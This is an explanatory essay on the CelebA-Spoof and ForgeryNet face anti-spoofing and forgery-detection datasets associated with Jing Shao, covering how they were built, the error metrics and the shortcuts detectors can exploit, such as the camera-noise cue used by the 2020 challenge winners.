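# ForgeryNet and CelebA-Spoof: Jing Shao's work on detecting forged and spoofed faces

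## Forged faces, spoofed faces and how detectors are scored

CelebA-Spoof and ForgeryNet are public collections of real and fake faces that researchers use to train and test software for detecting the fakes. In *CelebA-Spoof* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2020), the fakes are pictures of photos, screens and masks shown to a camera. In *ForgeryNet* (He, Gan and colleagues, 2021), the fakes are images and videos in which software has altered a face. CelebA-Spoof appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision and ForgeryNet at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, both leading venues in the field.

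Jing Shao (邵婧) is the corresponding author of both papers, the person who takes responsibility for a paper and answers questions about it. Yuanhan Zhang and Zhenfei Yin share first authorship of CelebA-Spoof, and Yinan He, Bei Gan, Siyu Chen and Yichun Zhou share it for ForgeryNet. Ziwei Liu is listed last on both, a position usually given to a senior author in computer science. The bylines do not show who designed the datasets and who built them.

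Shao received her doctorate in electronic engineering from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2016. She names Xiaogang Wang as her supervisor on her home page, and she worked closely with the university's Multimedia Lab under Xiaoou Tang. (Wang and Tang, with Ziwei Liu and Ping Luo, had published CelebA in 2015, the collection of celebrity photographs that supplied the live faces in CelebA-Spoof.) Her early papers are about crowds in video. By the time of the two datasets she was at SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition and other computer vision software and that paid for part of the work on CelebA-Spoof. One copy of the ForgeryNet paper, by He and colleagues, lists her only at SenseTime Research; the July 2021 version also lists Shanghai AI Laboratory, where she now works. Her list of *Publications* has seven papers on forged or spoofed faces, all from 2020 to 2022.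 Her later papers are first about evaluating models that handle images as well as text, and from 2024 mainly about the safety of large models. By July 2024 she headed the laboratory's Large Model Safety Team, according to Concordia AI (2024), an organisation that follows AI safety in China. At its forum in Shanghai that month she said that the risks of AI would intensify in particular domains, such as science. She is also the last-named author of the laboratory's report on the risks of the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). On her home page Shao says she is interested in properties of models besides accuracy, and names explainability, robustness, safety and generalization. She does not explain there why she began working on fake faces or connect that work with her later research.

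### A trick on the camera and a change to the file

Face anti-spoofing is the task of deciding whether the face in front of a camera is live or a spoof. A spoof, also called a presentation attack, is a physical object that someone shows to a camera to pass as a live face. Zhang and colleagues start from roughly this kind of attack, in which a stranger unlocks a phone by holding a printed photograph of its owner in front of the camera, then pays his own bills from the owner's e-wallet.

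A forger can make a politician appear to give a speech that he never gave. The forger films another person speaking, and a learned model makes the politician's mouth and expression follow that person's while keeping his face recognisable. ForgeryNet calls this technique face reenactment. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video showed President Zelensky calling on his troops to surrender. Viewers who looked closely soon recognised it as a fake, according to Futurum Careers, an online magazine for students.

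In the phone example, the camera works normally and produces an unaltered picture of a sheet of paper. Any sign of the attack is in the scene. Paper and screens are flat, unlike a face, and screens often show reflections. Zhang and colleagues use both cues by training a network to estimate depth and reflections as well as to classify the image as live or spoof.

The politician's case is nearly the reverse. The camera recorded a real head with real depth, and software later cut out the face, computed a new one and set it back into the frame. Any traces of the forgery are in the pixels. Compression and blurring, which images and videos commonly undergo before they reach a viewer, may smooth those traces away, as He and colleagues point out.

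So a detector trained to look for flat surfaces may miss the forged speech, and one trained to find the marks of face-altering software may miss a print of an unaltered holiday photo. An attacker can also combine the methods by playing a forged video on a tablet held up to the camera. An anti-spoofing system can then look for the flat screen, but the second filming may well blur the traces that a forgery detector needs.

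In everyday use, "deepfake" means any AI-made fake of a person. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it almost as broadly in *Deepfake Generation and Detection*, a survey that covers swapped faces, reenacted faces, talking faces driven by text or sound, and edits to features such as age. He and colleagues reserve it for fakes that swap one person's identity for another's. Their wider term is "face forgery", an image or video in which a learning-based method has changed a person's identity, expression or attributes. By these definitions, the video of the politician with borrowed mouth movements is a face forgery but not a deepfake, because his identity has not changed. A clip doctored with ordinary editing software, without a learned model, is a "cheapfake", which is neither a deepfake nor a face forgery.

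### From a score to an error rate

Detectors for spoofs and forgeries share one basic design. The detector takes in an image or video and outputs a number, which Pei and colleagues call a fake score. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system treats faces that score above it as fake and those below it as real.

Suppose a detector gives four live faces the scores 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and four spoofs the scores 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95. The live and spoof scores overlap, so any threshold the operator chooses will misclassify some live faces, some spoofs or both.

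| Threshold | Spoofs accepted as live | Live faces rejected as spoofs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 25% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 25% |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 25% |

The detector's attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs it accepts as live. Its bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces it rejects as spoofs. The average of the two is the ACER. At a threshold of 0.50, both rates are 25%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like the equal error rate because nobody has picked its threshold to make a result look better.

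The table also shows a weakness of the ACER, which is 25% in all three rows even though a bank would not regard them as equivalent. At 0.35, half of the bank's honest customers cannot log in, while at 0.65, half of the impostors can log in.

Real detectors do far better than this. On CelebA-Spoof's own test images, Zhang and colleagues report an APCER of 2.29% and a BPCER of 0.96% for the strongest version of their network. The ACER is (2.29 + 0.96) / 2 = 1.625, or about 1.63%. At these rates, the network accepts about one spoof in 44 and rejects about one live face in 104. An attacker may try more than once, however. If every attempt were independent of the last, which is doubtful, thirty attempts would give him about an even chance of getting through at least once.

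Zhang and colleagues state that they set the threshold at the equal error rate of the test images, where APCER and BPCER should agree. They report an equal error rate of 0.9% and a BPCER close to it, but their APCER is more than twice as high, and they do not explain why. Perhaps they worked out the APCER separately for each type of spoof and then combined the results, or took the worst type, as some earlier benchmarks do, although the formula they print for the overall figure counts all the spoofs together. The average is calculated correctly either way, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on small differences in APCER between this paper and others.

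AUC is another measure, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real item. The eight pictures make 16 pairs of one spoof and one live face. The spoof has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 81%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. ForgeryNet mostly uses AUC and accuracy, the share of right answers.

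Accuracy is a reasonable measure for ForgeryNet because the dataset has nearly equal numbers of real and fake items. It would be misleading for CelebA-Spoof, which has about three spoofs for every live face. A detector that labeled everything a spoof would be right about 75% of the time, but its ACER would be 50%, which better reflects how poorly it performs.

The last measure, HTER (half total error rate), is for the case where a detector meets faces from a different source. It too averages false acceptances and false rejections. The difference lies in the threshold, which the researcher fixes on one dataset and then carries over, unchanged, to another. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with τ(D₁) for the threshold from the first dataset and D₂ for the second:

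HTER(D₂) = [FAR(τ(D₁), D₂) + FRR(τ(D₁), D₂)] / 2

FAR is the false acceptance rate and FRR the false rejection rate. HTER is a harsher test than AUC. Suppose the phone's maker sets a threshold of 0.50, then fits a dimmer camera that halves every score. The order of the eight pictures does not change, so the AUC is still 81%. But the highest-scoring spoof now scores 0.475, so the phone accepts all four spoofs. It still refuses no live faces, and the HTER is 50%, the same as random guessing. A maker has to set the threshold before any attacks occur, so HTER better reflects how a working product will perform.

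### Why the data matter

Modern detectors learn from thousands of labelled examples rather than from hand-written rules about flatness or badly blended skin, so what they can learn depends on what the examples contain. Public datasets provide such examples and also let researchers compare methods. If every group tests its method on private pictures, a reader cannot tell whether a better score reflects a better method or easier pictures. Scores are also hard to compare when papers use different measures. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier work used inconsistent ones, and they report seven in the hope of making later results comparable.

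A shared test also stops being useful for ranking detectors once they all score near the top. According to the ForgeryNet paper, detectors had passed 99% accuracy on most existing forgery datasets by 2021.

Passing the test also does not prove that a detector has learned to recognise fakes. If a team films all its live faces in an office and all its spoofs in the corridor outside, a network trained on this material can get every answer right from the wallpaper alone. An accidental difference like this between the real and fake items in a dataset is called a shortcut, because it lets a model separate them without detecting fakery. Differences in camera model, file compression or image size work just as well for the network, and are much harder for a person to spot than wallpaper. Holding back some of the pictures for testing does not expose the problem, because they come from the same office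 and corridor.

The usual remedy is the cross-dataset test, in which researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another that different people made with different equipment. SiW, a 2018 set of live and spoof videos of 165 people, had become almost too easy by 2020. Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-18, a small standard network, recognised 100% of the class it was looking for while mistaking only 0.5% of the other class for it. Yet a more specialised method, trained on SiW and tested on the older CASIA-MFSD, had an HTER of 39.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is loose because the networks and measures differ, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' complaint that existing methods tended to over-fit, meaning that they learned the peculiarities of their training data and did poorly elsewhere.

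A detector may do badly on a second dataset because it relied on a shortcut, or because that dataset contains kinds of attack that the first one lacked. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut, since two datasets can share a quirk, especially if both teams drew their real faces from the same kind of source. The test is more convincing when the second dataset is newer than the first, because attacks keep changing. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, writes that AI-generated faces, voices and whole-body performances improved that year far beyond what many experts had expected. A detector's score on fakes from 2021 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes from 2026, which has to be tested directly.

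## CelebA-Spoof: photos, screens and masks shown to a camera

By 2020 researchers had at least thirteen public datasets for face anti-spoofing, most of them small. Replay-Attack and CASIA-MFSD, both from 2012, show 50 people each, and Oulu-NPU, from 2017, shows 55. CASIA-SURF has 1,000 people, but its makers recorded them all with one type of camera. Zhang and colleagues complain that most of these sets contain fewer than 200 people, filmed only indoors, and that some had become too easy to be useful. ResNet-18, the small network that had a perfect recall on SiW, also reached 99% on Oulu-NPU at the same false positive rate of 0.5%. (Recall is the share of the class it is looking for that a detector finds.)

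### From celebrity photographs to spoofs

Zhang and colleagues took the live faces from CelebA, an existing dataset with 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and removed 347 images that were posters, advertisements or cartoon portraits.

To choose pictures to print and display for the spoofs, the team ranked each person's CelebA images by face size and kept the top 20, or all of them if the person had fewer. According to the paper, this left 87,926 source images. But the paper also says that nobody in CelebA has more than 40 images, so the rule should have kept at least half of each person's images, or at least about 101,000 in total. Either the team made some further selection or one of the numbers is wrong.

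The team turned the source images into ten types of spoof:

- prints on photo paper, posters and A4 sheets
- paper cut-outs, labelled face mask, upper body mask and region mask
- pictures on the screens of PCs, tablets and phones
- 3D masks

One figure caption in the paper gives eleven types, but Zhang and colleagues name only these ten in the figure and in the chart of totals. The eleventh is probably "no attack", a label that their network has to give to live faces. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021), a survey of the field, lists the 3D masks as paper. The dataset has none of the more convincing resin or silicone masks found in some other collections.

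Eight hired collectors photographed these objects, and two annotators refined the labels. The collectors used 24 devices released between 2016 and 2019, mostly phones, with some tablets, laptops and a webcam. They had to photograph every type of spoof at five angles, tilting it by up to 30 degrees, and in four shapes called normal, inside, outside and corner (apparently a flat sheet and three ways of bending it). They worked indoors and outdoors, in normal, strong, dark and back light, though 77% of the spoof photos were taken indoors and 59% in normal light. Zhang and colleagues believe no earlier dataset had spoofs photographed outdoors.

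The dataset has 625,537 images, with about three spoofs for every live face. The survey lists 156,384 live images and 469,153 spoofs, but these are a quarter and three quarters of the total, so they may have been calculated from the ratio. The counts in the paper's own chart of spoof types add up to 443,152, about 26,000 fewer than the survey's count. The ten types are similar in size, with 41,549 to 49,074 images each.

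Zhang and colleagues count 43 attributes for each image, but 40 of them, such as hair colour, glasses and smiling, come from CelebA and describe live faces. The other three describe spoofs: the type of spoof, the lighting and the environment. The team divided the images into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. They put all the images of any one person into the same set, so a network can't do well on the test images by remembering faces.

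The size of CelebA-Spoof is less impressive given how the team reached it. In *Wild Face Anti-Spoofing Challenge 2023*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out that the dataset is homogeneous, with more than 60 images per person on average. They also criticise anti-spoofing datasets in general for repetitive collection under controlled conditions. They were presenting a rival dataset, but the figures support their point about CelebA-Spoof, because the collectors made roughly five spoofs from each source image. The dataset therefore has far fewer different portraits than pictures.

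### AENet and its extra outputs

Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train a network called AENet (Auxiliary Information Embedding Network). It uses a ResNet-18 that takes in a cropped face of 224 by 224 pixels. The main output classifies the face as live or spoof. Other outputs use the same internal features to predict the face attributes, the type of spoof and the lighting, which the paper calls semantic information. Another branch produces two maps of 14 by 14 cells, one for depth and one for reflections. The team left out the indoor/outdoor label because a cropped face shows little of the surroundings.

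Each output has a loss, a number that grows with its errors, and training adjusts the network to make the weighted sum of the losses smaller. With the semantic outputs the sum is:

L = L(live/spoof) + 1 × L(face attributes) + 0.1 × L(spoof type) + 0.01 × L(lighting)

Loss on lighting therefore counts one hundredth as much as loss on the main question. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, to balance the contributions of the losses. The weighting made AENet worse at classifying lighting. It scored 43.3% on mean average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right answers, while a network trained on lighting alone scored 57.1%.

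With the maps in place of the semantic outputs, the sum is:

L = L(live/spoof) + 0.1 × L(depth) + 0.1 × L(reflection)

To train the network, the team needed a depth map and a reflection map for each image. For the depth of live faces, they used estimates from PRNet, a program that reconstructs a face in three dimensions from one photograph. They set the depth of every spoof to zero, which is about right for a flat print but wrong for a 3D mask. For reflections, they set the map to zero for live faces and used the output of a reflection-separating program for spoofs.

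The extra labels can help a network tell live from spoof because a yes-or-no label alone lets it learn whatever difference happens to separate the two classes. If the network must also tell a phone screen from a poster, its features have to preserve something about glass and paper. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the labels help the model attend to cues in the image. The forty face attributes may also help simply because they partly repeat the live/spoof label. Training pushes AENet to give every attribute a low score on a spoof, even when the spoof shows a smiling woman in glasses, so the label "smiling" really means "live and smiling".

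The team ran an ablation, training versions of the network with some outputs missing to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the results on CelebA-Spoof's test images and those of BASN, an earlier and much larger network that also learns depth and reflections.

| Network | APCER | BPCER | ACER | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: live/spoof output only | 6.1% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 85.9% |
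| Semantic outputs only | 6.89% | 1.44% | 4.17% | 80.4% |
| Live/spoof and semantic outputs | 4.62% | 1.09% | 2.85% | 90.0% |
| Live/spoof output and maps | 5.34% | 1.19% | 3.26% | 86.7% |
| Full AENet | 2.29% | 0.96% | 1.63% | 87.3% |
| BASN | 4.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 90.9% |

The extra labels clearly reduce average error, and the semantic ones reduce it more than the maps do. They cannot replace the live/spoof label, since the network without a live/spoof output did worse than the baseline. Removing either the face attributes or the spoof type from the semantic version raised its ACER from 2.85% to 3.28%, while removing the lighting raised it only to 2.99%.

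The order changes at the strictest threshold, where BASN has the best recall and the full AENet falls behind its version without maps. Zhang and colleagues rightly emphasise that AENet's average error is 38% lower than BASN's, and AENet takes up 43 megabytes compared with BASN's 570. But an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would have reason to prefer BASN.

The maps helped with different attacks. Learning reflections cut the baseline's error on phone screens by 56% but increased it on prints. Learning depth helped with both prints and screens, and cut the error on posters by 81%. It was much less effective on A4 sheets, which the team traced to pictures taken in the dark.

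### Tests on unfamiliar spoofs and cameras

Real attackers will use objects and cameras that a dataset lacks. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by leaving some of theirs out of training. In one test they trained networks on two types of print, two types of cut-out and two types of screen, then tested them on A4 sheets, face masks cut from paper and PC screens. AENet had an ACER of 3.09%, against 4.11% for the baseline. These test attacks were only mildly new, as a network trained on photos and posters has already learned a good deal that applies to A4 prints. They left out 3D masks because the dataset had only one type.

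The other test grouped the cameras by image quality and evaluated the networks on groups they had not seen in training. AENet's average ACER was again 3.09%, against 5.05% for the baseline, but it varied by about two percentage points between groups. The figures for the version with semantic outputs and no maps are inconsistent. The paper reports an APCER of 4.01%, a BPCER of 1.24% and an ACER of 3.96%, but ACER is the average of the other two, which is about 2.63%. If those two rates are right, this simpler version did better than the full AENet.

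CASIA-MFSD was a harder test because a different team had made it, with different people and cameras. AENet's HTER on it was 27.6% after training on SiW and 11.9% after training on CelebA-Spoof. The comparison may not be entirely fair to SiW, which has no labels for face attributes. But even the baseline, which uses no extra labels, reached 14.3% after training on CelebA-Spoof, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data rather than the network's design.

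A larger network transferred worse. When the team replaced ResNet-18 with Xception, HTER on CASIA-MFSD rose to 13.1% for the full AENet and from 14.3% to 20.1% for the baseline. Yet Xception had improved AENet's result on the held-back spoof types, from 3.09% to 2.24%. Zhang and colleagues say the transfer was poor because heavier models tend to fit the training data, which would mean that these models learned features peculiar to CelebA-Spoof.

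### The 2020 challenge and the camera-noise shortcut

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2021) describe a public contest in *CelebA-Spoof Challenge 2020 on Face Anti-Spoofing*. Between August and October 2020, 134 participants registered and 19 teams made valid submissions. The teams could train only on CelebA-Spoof's public training set. The organisers, including Shao, tested the entries on about 30,000 hidden images that they had made in the same way as the public ones. They ranked teams by the share of spoofs detected at a threshold that rejects 0.5% of live faces.

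The top three teams, one from the company ZOLOZ and two from Meituan, detected 100% of the spoofs. ZOLOZ also scored 100% at the strictest threshold reported, which is one false alarm in a million in the results table but one in ten thousand in the text. With perhaps 7,500 live faces in the hidden set, either rate would mean no false alarms, so ZOLOZ had separated the live faces from the spoofs perfectly.

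ZOLOZ combined five kinds of model, including AENet and a ResNet-18 trained on the masks and outdoor spoofs that AENet tended to miss. Another model was given pictures with the face removed, because the team had noticed that spoofs shared similar screen borders, paper edges and backgrounds. Another used a "noise print", the slight pattern that a camera's processing and compression leave in the pixels. The team had observed that the live images came from the internet or social media, while the spoofs came straight from device cameras. So it measured 64 patterns of coarse and fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and trained a network on these measurements to tell live images from spoofs taken with phones, tablets and PCs.

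This was a clever way to win, but it is a shortcut like the one in the office and corridor example. When someone tries to unlock a phone, the same camera photographs the owner's face and the impostor's printed photo, so the noise print doesn't help tell them apart. A detector that relied on it alone would do no better than chance. Having learned that pictures straight from a phone camera are spoofs, it would reject both the impostor and the owner. The problem arose because the live faces were taken from CelebA. Keeping each person's images in one set could not remove it, since the hidden test images came from the same two sources.

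There is no good way to tell how much the shortcut contributed to the winning score, because the contest lacked detailed ablations and public code. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) criticizes it for this. The two Meituan teams describe no noise print and still detected every spoof at the ranking threshold, but a network can learn such a cue without anyone designing it in. Both teams trained some networks on small patches of the image, and the third-placed team found that enlarging small images by mirroring them worked much better than stretching them. Stretching would smooth away fine detail in the pixels, which could be camera noise but could equally be the texture of paper or a screen, a legitimate cue.

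Further objections in the review are that the hidden test set resembled the training data, that it contained no unknown types of attack, and that teams could use as many models as they liked. Wang and colleagues take the perfect scores as a sign that a dataset needs diversity as well as size. The organisers concede in the challenge report that the live images "could be more realistic instead of inheriting from the CelebA".

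AENet's result on CASIA-MFSD is the best evidence that a network trained on CelebA-Spoof learns more than how to tell web photos from device-camera images. CASIA-MFSD's makers filmed both the live people and the spoofs with their own cameras, so that distinction doesn't help there. If AENet had learned nothing else, its HTER should have been around 50%. It was 11.9%, so the network had evidently learned something about what prints and screens look like.

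I would not stretch this reply into a general defence, however.

CASIA-MFSD contains only prints and screen replays, which CelebA-Spoof covers well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, trained a much larger standard network, ViT-L, on CelebA-Spoof alone and got an HTER of 0.93% on CASIA-MFSD. The same network's HTER was 32.8% on HiFiMask, a set of realistic masks, and 29.4% on Oulu-NPU, which has only prints and replays. Unfamiliar masks might explain the HiFiMask result, but not the one on Oulu-NPU. A low error rate on CASIA-MFSD is therefore weak evidence that a network will do well on other datasets, even those with the same kinds of attack. Low error rates on CelebA-Spoof's own test images are even weaker evidence, because a network can use the shortcut on them.

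### Ambiguous labels and poor images

Four members of the CelebA-Spoof team, including Shao, later worked with a new co-author, Yichao Wu, on another weakness of the data. *Robust Face Anti-Spoofing with Dual Probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of noise in anti-spoofing datasets. Some labels are ambiguous, since a close crop of a face on a screen may not show whether the screen belongs to a phone, a tablet or a PC. Some labels are wrong, such as when an annotator marked a face on a tablet as live. And some images are so poor, for example because something covers most of the face, that no label helps much. The paper calls noise a severe problem in CelebA-Spoof but does not estimate how many images it affects.

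Their method, Dual Probabilistic Modeling (DPM), has one part for labels and one for images. An ordinary network turns each image into a fixed list of numbers, μ, and training pulls that list towards others with the same label. DPM also estimates an uncertainty, σ, and trains the semantic outputs on a randomly shifted version:

z = μ + εσ

Here ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution. When a label is doubtful, the network can learn a large σ, which reduces the label's influence on training.

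The part for images estimates a separate σ that grows as image quality falls, and uses it to reduce overconfidence. Each class has a centre, ω, and the score for a class depends on the image's distance from that centre:

score = exp(−(ω − μ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 from the live centre and 9 from the spoof centre. If σ² is 1, the two scores give 98% confidence that the face is live. If σ² is 10 because the picture is blurred, the confidence drops to 60%. Live is still the more likely class, but a system with a high threshold would no longer accept the face.

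DPM lowered the ACER on CelebA-Spoof from AENet's 1.63% to 0.83%. The ACER fell from 3.09% to 1.83% on the held-back spoof types, and from 3.09% to 0.73% on unfamiliar cameras. The camera figure is inconsistent, because ACER is the average of two error rates and the two printed for that test average 0.87%. At the strictest threshold, BASN still had the higher recall, at 90.9% compared with DPM's 89.28%.

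Much of AENet's remaining error came from a small number of poor-quality images. When the team used FaceQNet, a program that rates the quality of face images, to discard the worst 5% of the test set, AENet's ACER fell to 0.88% without DPM. DPM had roughly halved the error on CelebA-Spoof, but on CASIA-MFSD it reduced the HTER by only about a sixth, from 11.9% to 10.0%.

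## ForgeryNet: altered faces in images and videos

The live faces in CelebA-Spoof came from the web and the spoofs from the collectors' own cameras, so the winners of its contest could use the difference in source to tell them apart. ForgeryNet avoids this problem because He and colleagues drew the real faces from the same pool of videos as the faces they altered.

### From source video to finished fake

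The pool combined four existing datasets. CREMA-D has 7,442 clips of 91 actors performing six emotions, and RAVDESS has 24 professional actors delivering two set sentences in various moods. VoxCeleb2 and AVSpeech are much larger collections of YouTube clips. VoxCeleb2 shows celebrities, and AVSpeech shows people speaking with no background sound. The team took about 44,000 videos from each, so at least 85% of the source videos came from YouTube. They cut the YouTube videos to 6–10 seconds and extracted still images at 20 frames per second.

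They made the fakes in five steps:

1. A face detector finds the faces in a video, and a tracking program picks the person who appears in the most frames.
2. Software crops and aligns that face and converts it into whatever the forgery method needs, such as a set of landmarks or a 3D model.
3. One of 15 forgery methods produces an altered face.
4. Another program puts the altered face back into the picture. If the face now belongs to someone else, the program first matches the colours. It then blends the edge of the pasted area into its surroundings. In videos, the team also added slight motion blur, and compression or artificial upscaling, to hide jitter between frames.
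5. The team adds perturbations, to imitate what happens to pictures when people record and share them.

ForgeryNet uses 36 perturbations, including blur, noise, JPEG compression and colour shifts. According to He and colleagues, about 98% of the data received a random mix of two to four perturbations, 1% received one and 1% received none. One image might get a frosted-glass blur, then compression, then a change of brightness. Every frame of a video gets the same perturbations.

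The dataset has about 2.9 million images (1,457,861 fake and 1,438,201 real) and 221,247 videos (121,617 fake and 99,630 real). All 15 forgery methods produced images, and 8 of them also produced videos. The paper's abstract lists 7 "image-level" and 8 "video-level" approaches, which is easy to misread as meaning that only 7 produced images.

He and colleagues count more than 5,400 people. That is oddly low, since they say they chose the VoxCeleb2 videos to include all 6,112 of its celebrities. Perhaps some of these people dropped out at a later stage. An exact count is impossible because AVSpeech doesn't identify its speakers. For the same reason, to keep the people in the training set out of the validation and test sets, the team had to assume that each AVSpeech video shows a different person.

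### Two families of forgery

Eight of the 15 methods are identity-remained, meaning the face still belongs to the same person afterwards, and the other seven are identity-replaced.

| Family | Sub-type | Example | What the example does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-remained | Reenactment (3 methods) | FirstOrderMotion | Makes a face copy the pose and expression in another video |
| Identity-remained | Editing (5 methods) | SC-FEGAN | Redraws part of a face to follow a sketch |
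| Identity-replaced | Transfer (2 methods) | BlendFace | Brings in another person's identity and expression |
| Identity-replaced | Swap (3 methods) | FaceShifter | Brings in another person's identity but keeps the original expression |
| Identity-replaced | Stacked manipulation (2 methods) | DeepFakes-StarGAN2-Stack | Swaps the face, then edits features such as hair or age |

The two stacked methods combine others in the dataset, so there are 13 basic techniques. Both use StarGAN2, an editing method that counts as identity-remained when used alone, so the families are not fully separate.

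### Whether the real faces were perturbed too

The paper is unclear about whether the team perturbed real faces as well as fakes. If they had perturbed only the fakes, a network could have identified them by their blur and noise. The main text describes perturbing "the forgery data", while the appendix refers only to "data", but one figure shows two real faces alongside their perturbed versions.

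The results also suggest that the real images were perturbed in the same way. Xception, the standard network He and colleagues used as their baseline, was only 66.7% accurate when they trained it without extra perturbations. About 99% of the fakes carried at least one perturbation. If the real images had carried none, Xception could easily have used the perturbations to identify fakes, and it should have scored far higher.

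A smaller difference may remain in the videos, because He and colleagues describe applying the motion blur and upscaling in step 4 to forged frames but do not mention applying them to real ones. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) describes a remedy that Chai and colleagues had proposed for this kind of problem, which is to pass the real images through the same processing as the image generator's training data. The equivalent for ForgeryNet would have been to crop, blend and smooth some real faces without otherwise altering them, but He and colleagues do not report doing this.

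### The four tasks

The first task is to classify images. A detector sorts them into two classes (real or fake), three (real, identity-replaced or identity-remained) or sixteen (real or one of fifteen forgery methods).

The second is to mark which pixels a forger altered. To make the labels, the team converted the forged image and its original to greyscale and subtracted one from the other at every pixel:

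difference = |brightness in the forged image − brightness in the original|

They then normalised the differences within the face, so a higher value means a heavier alteration. They did this before adding perturbations, since blur or compression changes the whole picture and would have made the background look forged. Because they used greyscale, the label will show almost nothing if an edit changes the colour of someone's lips but not the brightness. The paper does not discuss this limitation.

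In the third task, a detector must classify a video in which only some parts are fake. For each fake video, the team picked one to four segments from a fully forged version and filled the rest with the original footage. Every segment, real or fake, lasts at least nine frames. In their survey *Deep Learning Technology for Face Forgery Detection*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) call ForgeryNet the first dataset to include videos that mix real and fake segments. Such videos are closer to what a careful forger would make, since he may need to change only one sentence of a speech.

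The fourth task is to find those segments. A detector proposes start and end points and gives each proposal a confidence score. To decide whether a proposal is correct, researchers divide the time it shares with a true segment by the total time the two cover, then compare the result with a threshold. Suppose the forgery runs from second 2 to second 6 and the detector proposes second 3 to second 7. They share three seconds and together cover five, so the overlap is 0.6. The proposal is correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

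Average precision turns these hits and misses into one score. In its usual form, the researcher goes down the list of proposals from most to least confident and, at each hit, notes what share of the proposals so far were hits. If a video has two forged segments, and the first and third proposals are hits, those shares are 1/1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.83. A segment that no proposal finds contributes zero. He and colleagues repeat the calculation at ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and average the results. (Their appendix describes the score at each threshold as the area under an ROC curve, which would ignore segments that the detector missed altogether. The main text says they follow ActivityNet, a benchmark for finding actions in video, and use interpolated average precision, so the appendix may just be loosely worded.)

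### Results on familiar forgeries

Detectors had passed 99% accuracy on most earlier datasets. On ForgeryNet's images, the eleven networks that He and colleagues tested had accuracies between 73.8% and 82.1%. Size helped only a little, since the best network, ResNeSt-101, has 46 million parameters and the smallest, with 1.7 million, still reached 76.2%. These results are from the validation set, which the team also used to choose the learning rates. That hardly matters here, because a ForgeryNet-trained model had an AUC of 90.09% on the test set, close to Xception's 90.12% on the validation set.

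Naming the exact method was harder. Xception's accuracy fell to 73.0% with three classes and 58.8% with sixteen. He et al. suggest that training with these finer labels helps a network tell real from fake, as the extra labels did for AENet on CelebA-Spoof, but the evidence here is much weaker. F3-Net, a detector that analyses fine detail, improved by about one percentage point with either set of labels. Xception improved by 0.2 points with sixteen classes and got slightly worse with three.

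The scores for marking altered pixels are high, with 96.3% for the best network at the lower of two thresholds. The paper calls this measure intersection over union, which normally compares the marked area with the truly altered area. But the text describes it as accuracy over all the pixels, and the printed formula counts the pixels where the predicted and true maps disagree, so the score is presumably the share where they agree. It is much easier to score well on that measure. If a forger changed 10% of a picture, a detector that marked nothing would score 90%. He and colleagues show a case in which their best network had trouble with a slight change to a beard, and another in which it marked a real face as altered.

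Detectors scored higher on videos than on images. SlowFast, a network designed to recognise actions, had an accuracy of 88.8% and an AUC of 93.9% on videos. Movement, which a still image can't show, may not be the reason, since the videos also involve only 8 of the 15 methods. When the team shuffled all the frames of each video into random order, SlowFast still had an accuracy of 85.0%, so most of what it used must have been visible without continuous motion.

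Some of SlowFast's errors may have occurred simply because the standard test used only the middle of each video. The network received 16 frames spread over a stretch of about 64. A ten-second video has at least 200 frames, so the forged segments could lie entirely outside that stretch. When the team tested the network on several stretches that covered the whole video, its AUC rose to 97.3%.

The simplest method for finding forged segments ran Xception on every frame and joined the frames it classified as fake, which gave an average precision of 62.83. SlowFast combined with BMN, a network built to find where events begin and end, reached 86.85. It still scored 80.02 when a predicted segment needed an overlap of 0.9 with the true segment to count as correct.

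### Unfamiliar forgeries and other datasets

All these networks were tested on the same forgery methods they had been trained on. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained networks on one family of methods and tested them on the other. The table gives the AUC.

| Network | Family in training | Tested on identity-replaced | Tested on identity-remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (images) | Identity-replaced | 92.8% | 74.9% |
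| Xception (images) | Identity-remained | 75.8% | 90.7% |
| SlowFast (videos) | Identity-replaced | 92.9% | 64.8% |
| SlowFast (videos) | Identity-remained | 61.5% | 95.5% |

SlowFast did better than Xception on the ordinary test, which used familiar forgeries, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Choosing a detector by the ordinary test alone would therefore have favored the weaker one for new forgeries. SlowFast's accuracy on the unfamiliar family was about 53% in both directions, barely better than chance.

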